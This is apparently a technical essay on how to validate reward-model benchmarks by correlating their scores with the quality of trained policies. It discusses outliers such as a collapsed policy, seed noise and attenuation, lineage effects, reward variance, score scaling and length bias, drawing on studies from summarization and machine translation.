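Researchers who study automatic summarization test metrics in much the same way. They have people rate summaries from several systems, then correlate the ratings with the metric. *Re-Examining System-Level Correlations of Automatic Summarization Evaluation Metrics* (Deutsch, Dror and Roth, 2022) recomputed Kendall's τ using only pairs of systems with similar metric scores.

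BERTScore, a metric based on a language model's representation of words, had a τ of 0.77 across all pairs of 16 systems, but only 0.42 for the 20% of pairs with the closest scores. ROUGE, an older metric that counts words and phrases shared with a human-written summary, had an overall τ of 0.45 on one dataset and 0.73 on another. These values fell to 0.08 and 0 for systems less than half a point apart. Recent papers that used ROUGE claimed an average improvement of half a point, so the metric was close to useless for the decisions researchers based on it.

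Deutsch and colleagues note that few pairs of systems are this close, and that the human ratings may be too noisy to rank such similar systems. Some of the drop could therefore come from errors in the ratings rather than in the metric. They recommend reporting the correlation for different sizes of score gap alongside the usual correlation. For reward models, a developer could use this to judge whether a two-point lead on a benchmark predicts a better policy.

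### One collapsed policy in R-Align

A single reward model can also make one metric look far better than another. The coefficients in *R-Align* for accuracy and for the fidelity score, which also requires the right reasons, include RRM-32B, whose policy collapsed during training. The final averages of the other six policies are enough to recalculate the correlations without it:

| Test pairs | Metric | As published | Without RRM-32B |
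|---|---|---|---|
| HelpSteer3 | Accuracy | 0.37 | 0.81 |
| HelpSteer3 | Fidelity score | 0.95 | 0.90 |
| RewardBench 2 | Accuracy | 0.38 | 0.66 |
| RewardBench 2 | Fidelity score | 0.92 | 0.81 |
| PPE human preference | Accuracy | 0.22 | 0.65 |
| PPE human preference | Fidelity score | 0.96 | 0.92 |

The fidelity score still leads on all three sets of pairs, but its lead shrinks from 0.5–0.7 to 0.1–0.3. With six reward models, differences of that size could easily be due to chance. Most of the published difference appears to come from one reward model.

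"Appears" is necessary because the average of 54.8 for RRM-32B's policy is inferred. Besides the HelpSteer3 coefficients, this value reproduces three of the other four coefficients to two decimals and gives 0.89 instead of 0.92 for the fourth, so it is probably close to the actual average.

RRM-32B weakens the correlation between accuracy and policy quality but strengthens the one between fidelity and policy quality. Its accuracy on HelpSteer3 is 74.7%, close to the average of the seven reward models, so its leverage is only 0.16. The policy trained with it did very badly, which doesn't fit a rising line for a model with average accuracy. Its fidelity score of 30.6% is the lowest of the seven, with a leverage of 0.57, so the same bad result fits the pattern of low scores predicting poor policies.

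A defender of the fidelity score can object to dropping RRM-32B as an outlier, because a metric is meant to predict such a collapse, and doing so was the most useful thing this one did. Choosing a slightly worse reward model lowers the policy's score by a point or two, while choosing RRM-32B ruins the training run. RRM-32B had the third-highest accuracy on HelpSteer3, so a developer who relied on accuracy would have had no warning. The fidelity score ranked it last on all three sets of pairs.

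This reply is right about what developers need, and it is a good reason to keep RRM-32B in the published results. But it changes the claim to one about detecting collapses, and the evidence for that claim includes only one collapse. A metric with no predictive value would have a 1 in 7 chance of ranking that reward model last out of seven.

The researchers also developed the metric after the collapse, while trying to explain it. Much of the evidence for the metric therefore comes from RRM-32B, the same reward model that prompted it. A stronger test would be to compute fidelity scores for new reward models, predict which ones will ruin a policy, and then train policies with them.

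### Outliers in machine translation

Researchers in machine translation dealt with the same problem years earlier. *Reward Models Are Metrics in a Trench Coat* (Gehrmann, 2025) argues that reward models and automatic evaluation metrics do much the same job, since both score generated text in place of a person. Yet the two fields seldom use each other's work, and citations between them made up less than 10% of the total in Gehrmann's analysis.

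Each year, the Conference on Machine Translation (WMT) compares automatic metrics with human ratings of the translation systems entered in its contest. In *Tangled up in BLEU*, Mathur, Baldwin and Cohn (2020) reanalysed the 2019 results, in which most metrics that use a reference translation had correlations above 0.8. They found that some of these correlations were high because the data included systems much worse than the rest.

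| Languages | Metric | All systems | Without outliers |
|---|---|---|---|
| English to German | YiSi-2 | 0.92 | −0.01 |
| English to German | BLEU | 0.97 | 0.81 |
| English to German | YiSi-1 | 0.99 | 0.92 |
| English to Kazakh | BLEU | 0.85 | 0.58 |
| Gujarati to English | BLEU | 0.83 | 0.97 |
| English to Russian | YiSi-2 | −0.77 | 0.13 |

BLEU counts phrases that a translation shares with a human reference. YiSi-1 compares the translation's meaning with that of the reference, and YiSi-2 compares it with that of the original text. For English to German, two of the 22 systems were outliers. Without them, YiSi-2 had no correlation with the human ratings.

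Outliers also hid differences between metrics. Mathur and colleagues repeatedly drew ten of the 22 systems at random. Whenever the worst system was among them, every metric had a correlation above 0.97. Removing the outliers made it clear that BLEU was worse than YiSi-1.

In the last two rows, removing an outlier had the opposite effect and raised the correlation. In each case, the outlier was a bad system that the metric had scored too highly, so leaving it out would have hidden a failure of the metric.

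To identify outliers, Mathur and colleagues looked only at the human ratings. A search that also used the metric scores might have flagged systems simply because the metric was wrong about them. For ratings s, they calculated

MAD = 1.483 × median(|s − median(s)|)

and removed every system more than 2.5 MADs from the median. They used medians because an extreme value shifts the mean and inflates the standard deviation, which can hide the very outlier one is looking for.

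For the 17 policies of Malik and colleagues, the median is 59.5 and the MAD is 1.48. The rule therefore removes reward models 11, 12 and 13, and the correlation with RewardBench 2 becomes −0.15. The rule divides this sample poorly. Nine policies have almost the same quality, which makes the MAD so small that even moderately weak policies count as outliers. Reward model 13 has the highest benchmark score and the third-worst policy, which is the kind of error a validation study should report. Reward model 14 has a similar score and also produced a weak policy, but it stays in because its policy is 2.49 MADs from the median. Grouping the reward models by how they were made is more sensible than using the rule.

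### When broken reward models belong in the sample

Whether to include deliberately broken reward models depends on the decision that the metric is supposed to support.

| Purpose of the metric | Reward models to include | Main result to report |
|---|---|---|
| Warn against reward models that ruin a policy | Decent ones and several that fail in realistic ways | Share of failures detected, and number of false alarms |
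| Choose from a shortlist | Only ones that a developer would consider | Correlation within that group |
| Compare progress over several years | The full range of quality found over that period | Overall correlation, and correlation among the best |

A test of whether a metric can warn of failures should include some bad reward models, but those trained on flipped labels don't represent the failures developers meet well. A competent team wouldn't release a reward model that prefers the worst answers. More realistic examples are RRM-32B, which has normal accuracy but bad reasons for its judgments, and a strong reward model whose lineage differs from the policy's. In Malik and colleagues' data, eight reward models led to policies at least one point worse than any policy from the decent group. A cutoff of 45 on RewardBench 2 would have flagged the three trained on flipped labels and missed the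 five with mismatched lineage, with no false alarms.

A study about choosing from a shortlist can still use a broken reward model as a control. If even a reversed reward model doesn't damage the policy, the training run or the outcome measure isn't working, and a weak correlation among the other reward models means little. Malik and colleagues describe their flipped reward models as controls. One or two are enough, since each takes as much computing time as a serious candidate, and they should be left out of the main correlation.

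Researchers should assign reward models to groups before training any policies, based on how each one was made or on its metric score. Excluding a reward model because its policy turned out badly does more harm than excluding it for a low metric score. If the relationship is linear, excluding low metric scores makes the correlation smaller but doesn't bias the slope. Excluding low outcomes biases both the correlation and the slope, and it removes the cases where a reward model scored well on the metric but produced a bad policy.

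A reward model that fails unexpectedly, as RRM-32B did, should therefore stay in the main result, alongside a second coefficient calculated without it. Leaving out each reward model in turn extends this check to the whole sample. A scatter plot with the groups marked and a table of all scores let readers try other ways of grouping the models.

In the PPO runs of Malik and colleagues, the three reward models with flipped labels scored lower on RewardBench 2 than all the others. Among nine decent reward models from the same lineage as the policy, the correlation between RewardBench 2 score and policy quality was −0.26 (95% interval −0.79 to 0.49), and the resulting policies differed by only 1.2 points. Five mismatched reward models scored between 65.8 and 72.6, and all of them led to worse policies than the decent ones did.

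## How noisy is the result for a single reward model?

The policies trained with Malik and colleagues' nine decent reward models differed by at most 1.2 points. Each policy has one published score, and a second training run with a different seed would have given a somewhat different score. If these chance differences are as large as the real differences between reward models, even a perfect metric will correlate only weakly with the policy scores.

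### Where the variance comes from

Suppose researchers train several policies with each reward model. The score of the policy from run j with reward model i is

Y_ij = μ + a_i + s_ij + e_ij

Here μ is the overall average, and a_i is the real effect of the reward model, meaning how far its policies would lie from μ on average over endless runs. The term s_ij is the luck of the training seed. The last term, e_ij, is measurement error, which arises because the researchers have a limited number of test prompts or votes. If the three terms are independent, their variances add up:

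Var(Y) = σ_a² + σ_s² + σ_e²

More votes or prompts reduce σ_e² but do nothing about σ_s², because they only measure the same lucky or unlucky policy more precisely.

Measurement error is often smaller than it looks, because researchers usually test all policies on the same prompts. A hard prompt lowers every policy's score, so it doesn't affect the comparison. *CircuitLens* (Chen, Jiao and colleagues, 2026) trained a 7-billion-parameter maths model on different selections of problems and compared two of the resulting policies on the 1,319 questions of GSM8K, a test of grade-school maths. The first policy solved 73 questions that the second missed, and the second solved 35 that the first missed. The difference of 2.9 percentage points has a standard error of 0.8 when calculated from these disagreements, but 1.3 if one wrongly assumes that the policies answered separate sets of questions.

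### Reliability and attenuation

Reliability is the share of the observed variance that reflects real differences between reward models. For an average over k runs, each measured separately, it is

rel_Y = σ_a² / (σ_a² + (σ_s² + σ_e²)/k)

The metric has a reliability rel_M, defined in the same way. Noise lowers the correlation between the two, an effect called attenuation, which the psychologist Charles Spearman described in 1904. The derivation takes three steps:

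1. Write each measurement as a true value plus an error. If the errors are independent of each other and of the true values, they add nothing to the covariance between metric and outcome.
2. The errors do increase both standard deviations. Since reliability is true variance divided by observed variance, the observed standard deviation is the true one divided by √rel.
3. A correlation is the covariance divided by both standard deviations, so the expected observed correlation r is roughly the true correlation θ times both square roots:

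r = θ · √(rel_M · rel_Y)

For example, suppose the real effects of the reward models have a standard deviation of 1 point, variation between seeds has a standard deviation of 1 point, and measurement error has a standard deviation of 0.5 points. Suppose also that the metric has a reliability of 0.9 and a true correlation of 0.80 with the outcome.

| Runs per reward model | Reliability of the outcome | Expected correlation |
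|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.44 | 0.51 |
| 3 | 0.71 | 0.64 |
| 5 | 0.80 | 0.68 |
| 10 | 0.89 | 0.72 |
| No limit | 1.00 | 0.76 |

When researchers train only one policy per reward model, a strong correlation between the metric and policy quality looks mediocre. The measured correlation stays below 0.80 however many policies they train, because the metric is noisy too.

### Noise in the metric

Part of the metric's noise comes from the limited number of test prompts. RewardBench 2 has 1,865 prompts in six parts, and the final score is the unweighted average of the six part scores. The smallest part has 102 prompts but counts as much as the largest, which has 495. For a reward model of medium quality, the standard error is about 1.3 points if one treats every part as ordinary accuracy. The scores of the nine decent reward models have a standard deviation of 5.9 points, so this error alone would reduce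 reliability to about 0.95.

The seed used to train the reward model also matters. Fine-tuning a language model to classify text is a similar task, and its results can be quite sensitive to the seed. In *Assessing the Macro and Micro Effects of Random Seeds* (2025), accuracy over five seeds had a standard deviation of 3.6 points (a variance of 12.8) on COPA, a test in which the model picks the more plausible of two causes or effects.

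Malik and colleagues provide a more direct clue. Two pairs of their 17 reward models have the same base model, training data, learning rate and number of passes through the data:

| Pair | RewardBench 2 | Best-of-16 average | Policy average after PPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 and 7 | 60.0 and 58.9 | 53.6 and 53.0 | 59.5 and 60.3 |
| 13 and 14 | 72.6 and 72.1 | 56.4 and 55.7 | 54.5 and 55.8 |

The researchers don't explain how the members of each pair differ. They trained reward models with several seeds, so a different seed is a likely explanation, though the published list of settings is incomplete (it also omits which reward models had swapped labels). If so, the seed changes the benchmark score very little compared with the 19-point range of the decent reward models. The differences after PPO are more serious, since policies 4 and 7 are 0.8 points apart, which is two-thirds of the range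 of all nine policies.

Whether the effect of a reward model's seed counts as noise depends on whether the claim is about specific weights or about a training recipe. Developers who download a reward model get specific weights. If the study used those same weights for both the metric and the training run, the seed's effect is a real property of that reward model and belongs in a_i. Developers who reuse the recipe, as Malik and colleagues advise, will get new weights from a new seed, so for a claim about recipes the old seed's effect is noise. This noise affects both the metric and the outcome, which breaks the assumption of independent errors and can make the correlation across recipes look stronger than it is.

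### How much do training seeds matter?

The same problem arose earlier in research on game-playing agents, where a handful of runs per game was the norm. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning at the Edge of the Statistical Precipice*, Agarwal, Schwarzer and colleagues (2021) showed that conclusions in this research based on average scores could change after accounting for the uncertainty from so few runs. They urged researchers to report intervals.

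Recent work on language models includes several direct measurements of this noise. Most use GRPO, which samples several answers to each prompt and rewards each one relative to the others. *WinDOM* (2026) trained models to locate items on a computer screen, and ran GRPO three times from identical weights. The seed determined which 8,000 prompts the policy saw, their order, and which answers it sampled. Accuracy varied between runs by 0.9 points on the project's own test and by 0.4 and 0.6 points on two others.

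*QLPO* (2026) reports averages over five benchmarks. *Bringing Value Models Back* (2026) reports averages over six and also covers VC-PPO, a variant of PPO. *Correctness vs Efficiency* (2026) measures success on hard programming problems. *When Correct Solutions Repeat* (2026) uses problems from AIME, a high school mathematics competition. Some of the standard deviations below come from the published scores of individual runs.

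| Source | Outcome | Runs | Standard deviation between runs (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Bringing Value Models Back*, GRPO and VC-PPO | Average of six benchmarks | 3 | 0.4 for both |
| *QLPO*, GRPO | Average of five benchmarks | 3 | 0.5 and 0.7 for two models |
| *Correctness vs Efficiency*, 32 billion parameters | Programming | 3 | 0.5 or less |
| *Correctness vs Efficiency*, 7 billion parameters | Programming | 3 | 0.7 to 1.0 |
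| *When Correct Solutions Repeat*, GRPO | AIME, one attempt | 3 | 0.6 |
| *When Correct Solutions Repeat*, GRPO | AIME, at least one success in 256 attempts | 3 | 2.3 |
| Chen and colleagues, GRPO | GSM8K | 5 | 0.6 to 2.5, depending on the training problems |

The standard deviation is typically about half a point to one point, and is lower for averages over many tasks and perhaps for larger models. The two AIME rows differ even though they come from the same three policies, so the noise also depends on how researchers score the answers. A standard deviation from three runs is very imprecise. If the true distribution is normal, an estimate of 0.4 is compatible with a true value anywhere from 0.2 to 2.5. These experiments don't compare learned reward models, and most involve maths or programming, where a program can check the answer, so seed noise in ordinary RLHF could be larger or smaller.

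Differences between seeds can be large and lopsided. In *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language*, Kirouane and Petrocheilos (2026) fine-tuned models to reason in Greek and repeated one configuration with three seeds. Two runs scored 76.2 and 76.4, and the third scored 68.7. The third policy failed to give its answer in the requested format 41% of the time, compared with 10% and 3% for the others. The standard deviation of 4.4 points was about twice the error from having only 1,000 test questions, and the spread between seeds was larger than every effect of data or training recipe they had measured.

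This was supervised fine-tuning, but Chen and colleagues had a similar case in the other direction with reinforcement learning. Four of their five GRPO runs on the same selection of problems scored between 83.7 and 86.0 on GSM8K, and the fifth scored 90.0. A single run can therefore make a reward model look much better or worse than it is.

Testing adds further noise because a policy that samples its answers gets a different score on each run. *A Sober Look at Progress in Language Model Reasoning* (2025) tested nine finished models 20 times each on small maths benchmarks and found standard deviations of 5 to 15 points. AIME 2024 has only 30 problems, so one more correct answer raises the score by over 3 points. Averaging many attempts at each problem removes most of this noise. If a hosted model judge grades the outcomes, fixing the seed may not make its verdicts repeatable. *Learning POMDP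 World Models from Observations with Language-Model Priors* (2026) reports that its language model provider gave varying results even with a fixed seed.

### Two studies with very different reliability

In the human-vote study of Frick and colleagues, the Arena scores of the nine trained policies have a standard deviation of 17.4 points. The published confidence intervals imply a standard error of about 4.7 points from the limited number of votes. Subtracting the error variance leaves a reliability of

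1 − 4.7² / 17.4² = 0.93

Vote noise would therefore lower a correlation by only about 4%. This figure doesn't include variation between training seeds, because the researchers trained just one policy with each reward model. All nine reward models ranked the same 16 candidate answers to each prompt, and the randomly chosen rank of the rejected answer was also the same for all of them. Sharing these random choices makes the comparison fairer, but it doesn't show how much the scores would change in a second run.

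The next table shows what different amounts of seed noise would mean. The last column is the correlation to expect from a perfect metric.

| Standard deviation from seeds (Arena points) | Equivalent change in win rate (percentage points) | Reliability | Expected correlation of a perfect metric |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0.93 | 0.96 |
| 5 | 0.7 | 0.84 | 0.92 |
| 10 | 1.4 | 0.60 | 0.77 |
| 15 | 2.2 | 0.19 | 0.43 |

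If changing the seed typically shifted a policy's win rate by just 1.4 percentage points, even a perfect metric would be expected to reach a correlation of only 0.77, which is what Frick and colleagues found for accuracy. So either seed noise was smaller than that, accuracy was an almost perfect metric, or chance raised the correlation. The first explanation seems the most plausible, but one run for each of nine reward models isn't enough to be sure. Training a second policy with even a few of the reward models would have given a rough estimate of the seed noise.

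The problem is much worse for the nine decent reward models of Malik and colleagues. Their policies' scores have a standard deviation of 0.39 points, about the same as the lowest seed noise for a benchmark average in the earlier table. Nine runs that differed only in their seed, with a standard deviation of 0.4, would span 1.2 points on average, the same range as these nine policies. The reliability of the outcome could therefore be close to zero. If it is, we can conclude almost nothing about the benchmark from the correlation of −0.26 between its scores and the policies' scores.

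Seed noise may be lower in these scores than in the other experiments, because each score is the best of several checkpoints and settings, and a maximum varies less than a single result. For example, the best of three independent runs has a standard deviation about 25% lower than that of one run.

This objection does not apply to the larger differences in the same study. The five policies trained with mismatched reward models scored 3.6 points lower on average than the nine decent ones. Even if scores varied between seeds with a standard deviation of 1 point, the standard error of that difference would be only 0.56 points.

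### Repeated runs are not extra reward models

Suppose researchers train five policies with each of nine reward models. They now have 45 policy scores, but the metric has only nine different values. In the invented example with a true correlation of 0.80, there are two ways to calculate the result:

| Method | Expected correlation | Cases assumed | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Treat every run as a separate case | 0.51 | 45 | 0.25 to 0.70 |
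| Average the five runs first | 0.68 | 9 | 0.03 to 0.93 |

The first method gives a narrower interval, but that interval doesn't contain the true correlation. The method uses single-run outcomes, whose noise lowers the coefficient, and it calculates the interval as if the study had five times as many reward models, which makes the interval too narrow.

Chen and colleagues tested whether a policy's reward during training predicts its accuracy on benchmarks afterwards. They used seven training conditions with three or five seeds each, for a total of 29 runs. The correlation was −0.18 across runs and 0.03 across the averages of the seven conditions. Both correlations are weak, but the second is much more uncertain. The interval for the first would be −0.51 to 0.20 if the 29 runs were independent, while the interval for the seven averages is −0.74 to 0.77. The experiment therefore can't rule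 out a strong positive or negative correlation across conditions.

The two coefficients also measure different things. The correlation across runs partly reflects whether a run that gets a high reward by luck also does well on the benchmarks. In a validation study, the metric has the same value for every run with a given reward model, so differences between those runs contain no information about the metric.

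Averaging works well when every reward model has the same number of runs. *Learning POMDP World Models from Observations with Language-Model Priors* does the same with test episodes, averaging the three for each of its ten seeds and then calculating an interval from the ten averages.

If the numbers of runs differ, a model with two levels is better:

Y_ij = α + β·M_i + u_i + ε_ij

M_i is the metric score, and β is the expected change in the outcome for each point of the metric. u_i is how far reward model i truly is from the line, and ε_ij is the noise of a single run. With k runs, the average for a reward model varies around the line with variance σ_u² + σ_ε²/k. Extra runs reduce only σ_ε²/k, so beyond some point they add less than a new reward model would.

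Ignoring variation between seeds can make weak evidence look conclusive. When Chen and colleagues compared two single policies question by question on GSM8K, the difference had a p-value of 0.0003. That test shows that these two policies differ, but it doesn't show that the two ways of selecting training problems differ in their effects. They also fitted a statistical model to 21,530 answers from ten runs on three benchmarks, with separate terms for seeds and questions. It gave a 91.3% probability that the selection method had a positive effect, which is suggestive but much weaker evidence. The effect also varied from seed to seed by more than its average size.

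### Should a correlation be corrected for noise?

Dividing an observed correlation by √(rel_M · rel_Y) estimates the true correlation. This makes studies with different amounts of noise easier to compare. In the invented example, one study might report 0.51 from single runs and another 0.68 from averages of five, even though the true correlation is the same. The correction also helps researchers decide whether they need a better metric or a more precise experiment. Since developers can't know in advance which seed will do well, they should choose a reward model by its average outcome, which is what the corrected correlation describes.

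The main argument against this correction is that reliability is hard to estimate. Chen and colleagues' GSM8K scores, from four training conditions with five runs each, imply a reliability of 0.27 for one run and 0.65 for an average of five runs, but the 95% interval for the first figure extends from 0 to 0.89. For the average of five benchmarks, the four conditions differ by less than seed noise alone would predict, so the estimated reliability is zero and the correction would require dividing by zero. When reliability is low, the correction can produce correlations above 1. It also widens the confidence interval, and it gives the wrong answer if the errors in the metric and outcome are related, for example because both depend on the same flawed gold model.

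A developer has to choose a reward model using the benchmark as it exists, with its limited number of prompts. To judge how well the benchmark supports that choice, researchers should correct the correlation only for noise in the outcome, dividing it by √rel_Y. Correcting for noise in the metric as well, using rel_M, is useful for estimating whether a longer version of the benchmark would predict better.

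Correcting for noise in the votes that Frick and colleagues collected raises the correlation from 0.77 to 0.80 and changes the interval from 0.22–0.95 to 0.23–0.99. The correction makes little difference because the remaining uncertainty comes from the small number of reward models and the unmeasured seed noise.

Noise also probably doesn't explain the low correlations that Shang and colleagues found. If the metric were measured perfectly, their three-run averages would need a reliability of 0.25 to reduce a true correlation of 0.8 to 0.4, which corresponds to 0.10 for a single run. Attenuation also can't turn a positive correlation negative, although chance can in a sample of 13 reward models.

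Researchers should therefore report both the corrected and observed coefficients, along with the number of runs and the reliability used. If each reward model has only one run, they can correct for noise from votes or test prompts, but they should state that the result still includes an unknown amount of seed noise.

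## What must be held fixed, and what must be varied?

Averaging over training runs reduces the effect of luck, but not the effect of systematic differences between reward models. If the reward models that score highest on the metric also suit the policy better, received more tuning or favour long answers, those differences may produce the correlation between the metric and the trained policy's quality. Researchers can hold such a factor fixed, or vary it on purpose and measure its effect.

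### Lineage

Malik and colleagues advise developers to build the reward model on a model from the same lineage as the policy. Seven of their 17 reward models allow a fairly clean test because they were all trained at the same learning rate, for one pass through data with unswapped labels. They differ in base model and preference data. The policy was always Tulu 3 8B SFT. Where two reward models share a recipe, the table gives their average.

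| Base model | Preference data | Reward models | RewardBench 2 | Best-of-16 average | Policy average after PPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tulu 3 8B SFT | Tulu | 2 | 59.5 | 53.3 | 59.9 |
| Tulu 3 8B SFT | Skywork | 1 | 65.8 | 49.2 | 58.5 |
| Tulu 3 8B SFT | Both | 1 | 68.0 | 53.8 | 60.4 |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | Tulu | 1 | 69.5 | 54.7 | 56.4 |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | Both | 2 | 72.4 | 56.1 | 55.2 |

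With the Tulu data, switching the reward model's base to Llama raised the benchmark score by 10 points and lowered the policy average by 3.5. With both datasets, the benchmark score rose by 4.4 points and the policy average fell by 5.2. The Llama-based reward models did slightly better in best-of-16, although Tulu 3 8B SFT wrote those answers too. They could therefore judge this model's answers, and they did worse only when the policy was trained on their scores.

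Both base models descend from Llama-3.1-8B and differ only in their later training. Reward models built on Tulu 3 8B RL, which comes from a later stage of the policy's own training, worked well (59.8 and 59.9). The team didn't try less closely related models because PPO is complicated to run when the reward model and the policy use different tokenizers.

Malik and colleagues don't test why lineage matters. One possible reason is self-preference, since even reward models trained on the same data favoured their own base model's answers. A Llama-based reward model might therefore pull a Tulu policy towards Llama's way of writing, raising the reward without improving the answers.

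The experiment also can't distinguish a poor match between reward model and policy from a poor reward model, because it has only one policy. Llama-based reward models might be worse for PPO with any policy. A crossed design would settle this by training a Tulu policy and a Llama policy, each with Tulu-based reward models and, separately, with Llama-based ones. If lineage is the cause, the Llama-based reward models should train the Llama policy better than the Tulu-based ones do.

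Evidence on lineage from other studies is mixed. Shang and colleagues trained Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct with 13 public reward models, and the largest gain came from GRM-Llama3.2-3B, which shares its base model with the policy. The second largest came from a reward model built on Google's Gemma. In the DPO experiment of Frick and colleagues, the policy was Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, but Skywork-Reward-Llama-3.1-8B, which is also based on Llama 3.1, ranked sixth of nine reward models, behind InternLM2-7B-Reward in third. The reward models differ in many other ways, so their ranks are weak evidence about the effect of lineage alone.

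Self-preference can distort the metric as well. If one model wrote most of the chosen answers in a benchmark, reward models from its lineage get an unearned advantage. RewardBench 2 limits this by using answers from 20 models. In its instruction-following part, all the answers to a prompt come from the same model. Malik and colleagues did this to keep general answer quality equal, but it also rules out a preference for one model's answers over another's.

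### Training prompts

Malik and colleagues also report that PPO gives worse results when the reward model's training prompts differ from the PPO prompts. In the table, replacing the Tulu data with the Skywork data lowered the policy average by 1.4 points. A second Skywork-only reward model, trained for two passes through the data, led to a policy average of 57.0. Adding the Tulu data back removed the deficit.

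This evidence is weaker than the evidence on lineage. A gap of 1.4 points between single runs could be mostly seed noise. The datasets also differ in more than their prompts. The Tulu data has 270,000 pairs judged by GPT-4o and includes answers from Tulu 3 8B SFT itself, while the Skywork data has 80,000 pairs from existing collections. The Skywork-only reward models already scored lower in best-of-16 (49.2 and 50.0, against 53.3 with the Tulu data), where PPO prompts play no role, so they may just have been worse at judging this policy's answers.

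A cleaner experiment would train two reward models on the same number of pairs, with answers from the same language models and labels from the same judge, and vary only the prompts. Researchers would then use each reward model to train two policies, one on the prompts used to train that reward model and one on the prompts used to train the other. In a study of some other factor, researchers can avoid the problem by training every reward model on the same prompts.

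### Reward variance

A reward model can rank answers perfectly and still be a slow teacher. Razin, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?*, trace this to reward variance, the variance of the scores that a reward model gives to the policy's own answers to a prompt:

Var = average of (r(x, y) − V(x))²

V(x) is again the average score of the policy's answers. Reward variance also equals half the average squared difference between the scores of two independently drawn answers, so it is low when the reward model gives similar scores to the answers that the policy usually writes.

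To see why this slows training, take a simplified policy that has one adjustable number, a logit, for each answer. Raising an answer's logit makes the answer more likely. Ignoring the KL penalty, training changes the logit of answer y at the rate

π(y|x) · (r(x, y) − V(x))

If every likely answer scores close to the average, every bracket is close to zero and the policy hardly moves. In this invented example, two reward models use the same scale from 0 to 1:

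| Answer | Probability under the policy | Score from F | Score from G |
|---|---|---|---|
| Excellent | 20% | 1.00 | 1.0 |
| Fair | 40% | 0.99 | 0.2 |
| Poor | 40% | 0.98 | 0.4 |
| Gibberish | almost 0% | 0.00 | 0.0 |

Reward model F orders all six pairs correctly. G misorders the fair and poor answers, so its accuracy is 83%. But almost all of F's scale separates the other answers from one that the policy never writes. The average score is 0.988 for F and 0.44 for G, so the logit of the excellent answer initially rises at a rate of 0.2 × 0.012 = 0.0024 with F and 0.2 × 0.56 = 0.112 with G, which is about 47 times as fast.

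Razin and colleagues proved more generally that the time needed to raise the expected reward by a fixed amount is at least proportional to the inverse cube root of the average reward variance, so a variance 1,000 times smaller makes this minimum ten times longer. For the simplified policy, they also proved that training with a perfectly accurate reward model can be slower, by any factor, than training with an almost completely inaccurate one. This result doesn't apply to best-of-N, where a perfectly accurate reward model is always the best choice.

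The researchers tested the theory by training Pythia-2.8B, a small open model, with six reward models. They trained five of the reward models on preference pairs, varying the share of prompts that used the policy's own answers from 0% to 100%. The remaining prompts used answers from a public dataset. They made the sixth by squeezing the gold reward's scores closer together without changing their order. They put all the reward models on the same scale before measuring variance.

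| Reward model | Reward variance | Accuracy on the policy's answers | Accuracy on dataset answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% own answers | 0.630 | 66.0% | 63.0% |
| 75% | 0.616 | 65.6% | 73.2% |
| 50% | 0.555 | 64.0% | 75.8% |
| 25% | 0.438 | 61.6% | 75.4% |
| 0% | 0.314 | 58.7% | 76.2% |
| Squeezed gold reward | 0.111 | 100% | 100% |

After one pass through the prompts, the gain in gold reward had a Pearson correlation of 0.83 with reward variance and −0.51 with accuracy on the dataset answers. The average of variance and accuracy had the highest correlation, at 0.94. With six reward models, the 95% confidence interval for the 0.83 correlation is 0.07 to 0.98. The negative correlation for accuracy is partly due to the squeezed gold reward, which the researchers built to be both accurate and slow. They warn that the relationship can differ in other sets of reward models.

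High variance isn't enough either. In a second experiment with four public reward models, RM-Gemma-2B had the highest variance for every policy, and training against it raised its score the most, but it was too inaccurate to produce the best gold reward. Shang and colleagues later used RM-Gemma-2B to train Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct with the same gold model, prompt dataset and training method, and it produced the second-largest of 13 gains.

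The training budget also affects the ranking. In the Pythia experiment, one imperfect reward model beat the unmodified gold reward for the first couple of passes, but with longer training the gains from imperfect reward models levelled off sooner. Accurate reward models also tended to reach a given gold reward at a lower KL divergence. Comparing policies after the same number of steps therefore favours high-variance reward models, while comparing them at the same KL divergence favours accurate ones. Reporting results after both a short and a long run shows whether a study's conclusion depends on the training budget.

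### Score scale, KL penalty and tuning effort

Multiplying all of a reward model's scores by c multiplies its reward variance by c². It also weakens the KL penalty, because

c · r − β · KL = c · (r − (β/c) · KL)

Doubling the spread of a reward model's scores effectively halves the penalty, so using the same penalty coefficient β for every reward model is fair only if their scores share a scale. Shang and colleagues subtracted the average score in each training batch and divided by the standard deviation, then used the same learning rate and a β of 0.01 for every reward model.

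Normalisation equalises the overall spread of scores but not the spread within a prompt. Suppose the scores of two reward models each have a total variance of 1 after normalisation. In the first, 60% of the variance is between answers to the same prompt. In the second, only 10% is, because its scores depend mostly on the prompt. A policy still learns more slowly from the second. The comparison should include this difference because it is a real property of the reward model, unlike an arbitrary choice of units.

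*EnGRICH* (2026), which trains generative reward models on written human critiques, uses a stricter method. During training, the reward model compares the policy's answers in a knockout tournament in which an answer drops out after two losses. An answer that finishes in place ρ among K gets the reward

1 − (ρ − 1)/(K − 1)

With five answers and no ties, the rewards are always 1, 0.75, 0.5, 0.25 and 0, so the reward models can differ only in how they order the answers. This isolates the quality of the ordering, but a developer who plans to train on raw scores would learn nothing about their spread. *EnGRICH* also uses the same prompts, starting policy, optimisation settings and generation budget in all four training conditions, and its evaluators are independent of the reward models.

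Identical settings can still favour one reward model if the researchers tuned them on it. Tuning separately for each reward model avoids this but creates a new bias if some get more attempts. A fair compromise is to try the same short list of learning rates and penalties with every reward model, then choose the settings for each using prompts excluded from the final evaluation. If the budget doesn't allow that, researchers can tune with a reward model that isn't in the study, freeze the settings, and repeat training under a second setting for only the highest- and lowest-scoring reward models.

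### Answer length

Length bias may explain part of a policy's measured gain. In *R-Align*, the policy trained with the best reward model improved by 7.8 points on average, but the improvement was uneven:

| Benchmark | Starting policy | Policy trained with the best reward model |
|---|---|---|
| Arena-Hard (chat) | 26.5 | 60.2 |
| WildBench (chat) | 72.8 | 92.6 |
| MultiChallenge (long conversations) | 42.9 | 55.7 |
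| AIME 2025 (maths) | 67.6 | 67.2 |
| GPQA (science) | 60.9 | 60.3 |

The three conversational benchmarks account for the entire gain, and scores on the other five together fell slightly. The policy could have become better at conversation, or it could have learned a style that judges like. *R-Align* used a length control during PPO, so the gain is less likely to come from padding alone. Reporting each policy's average answer length would help readers judge how much padding remains.

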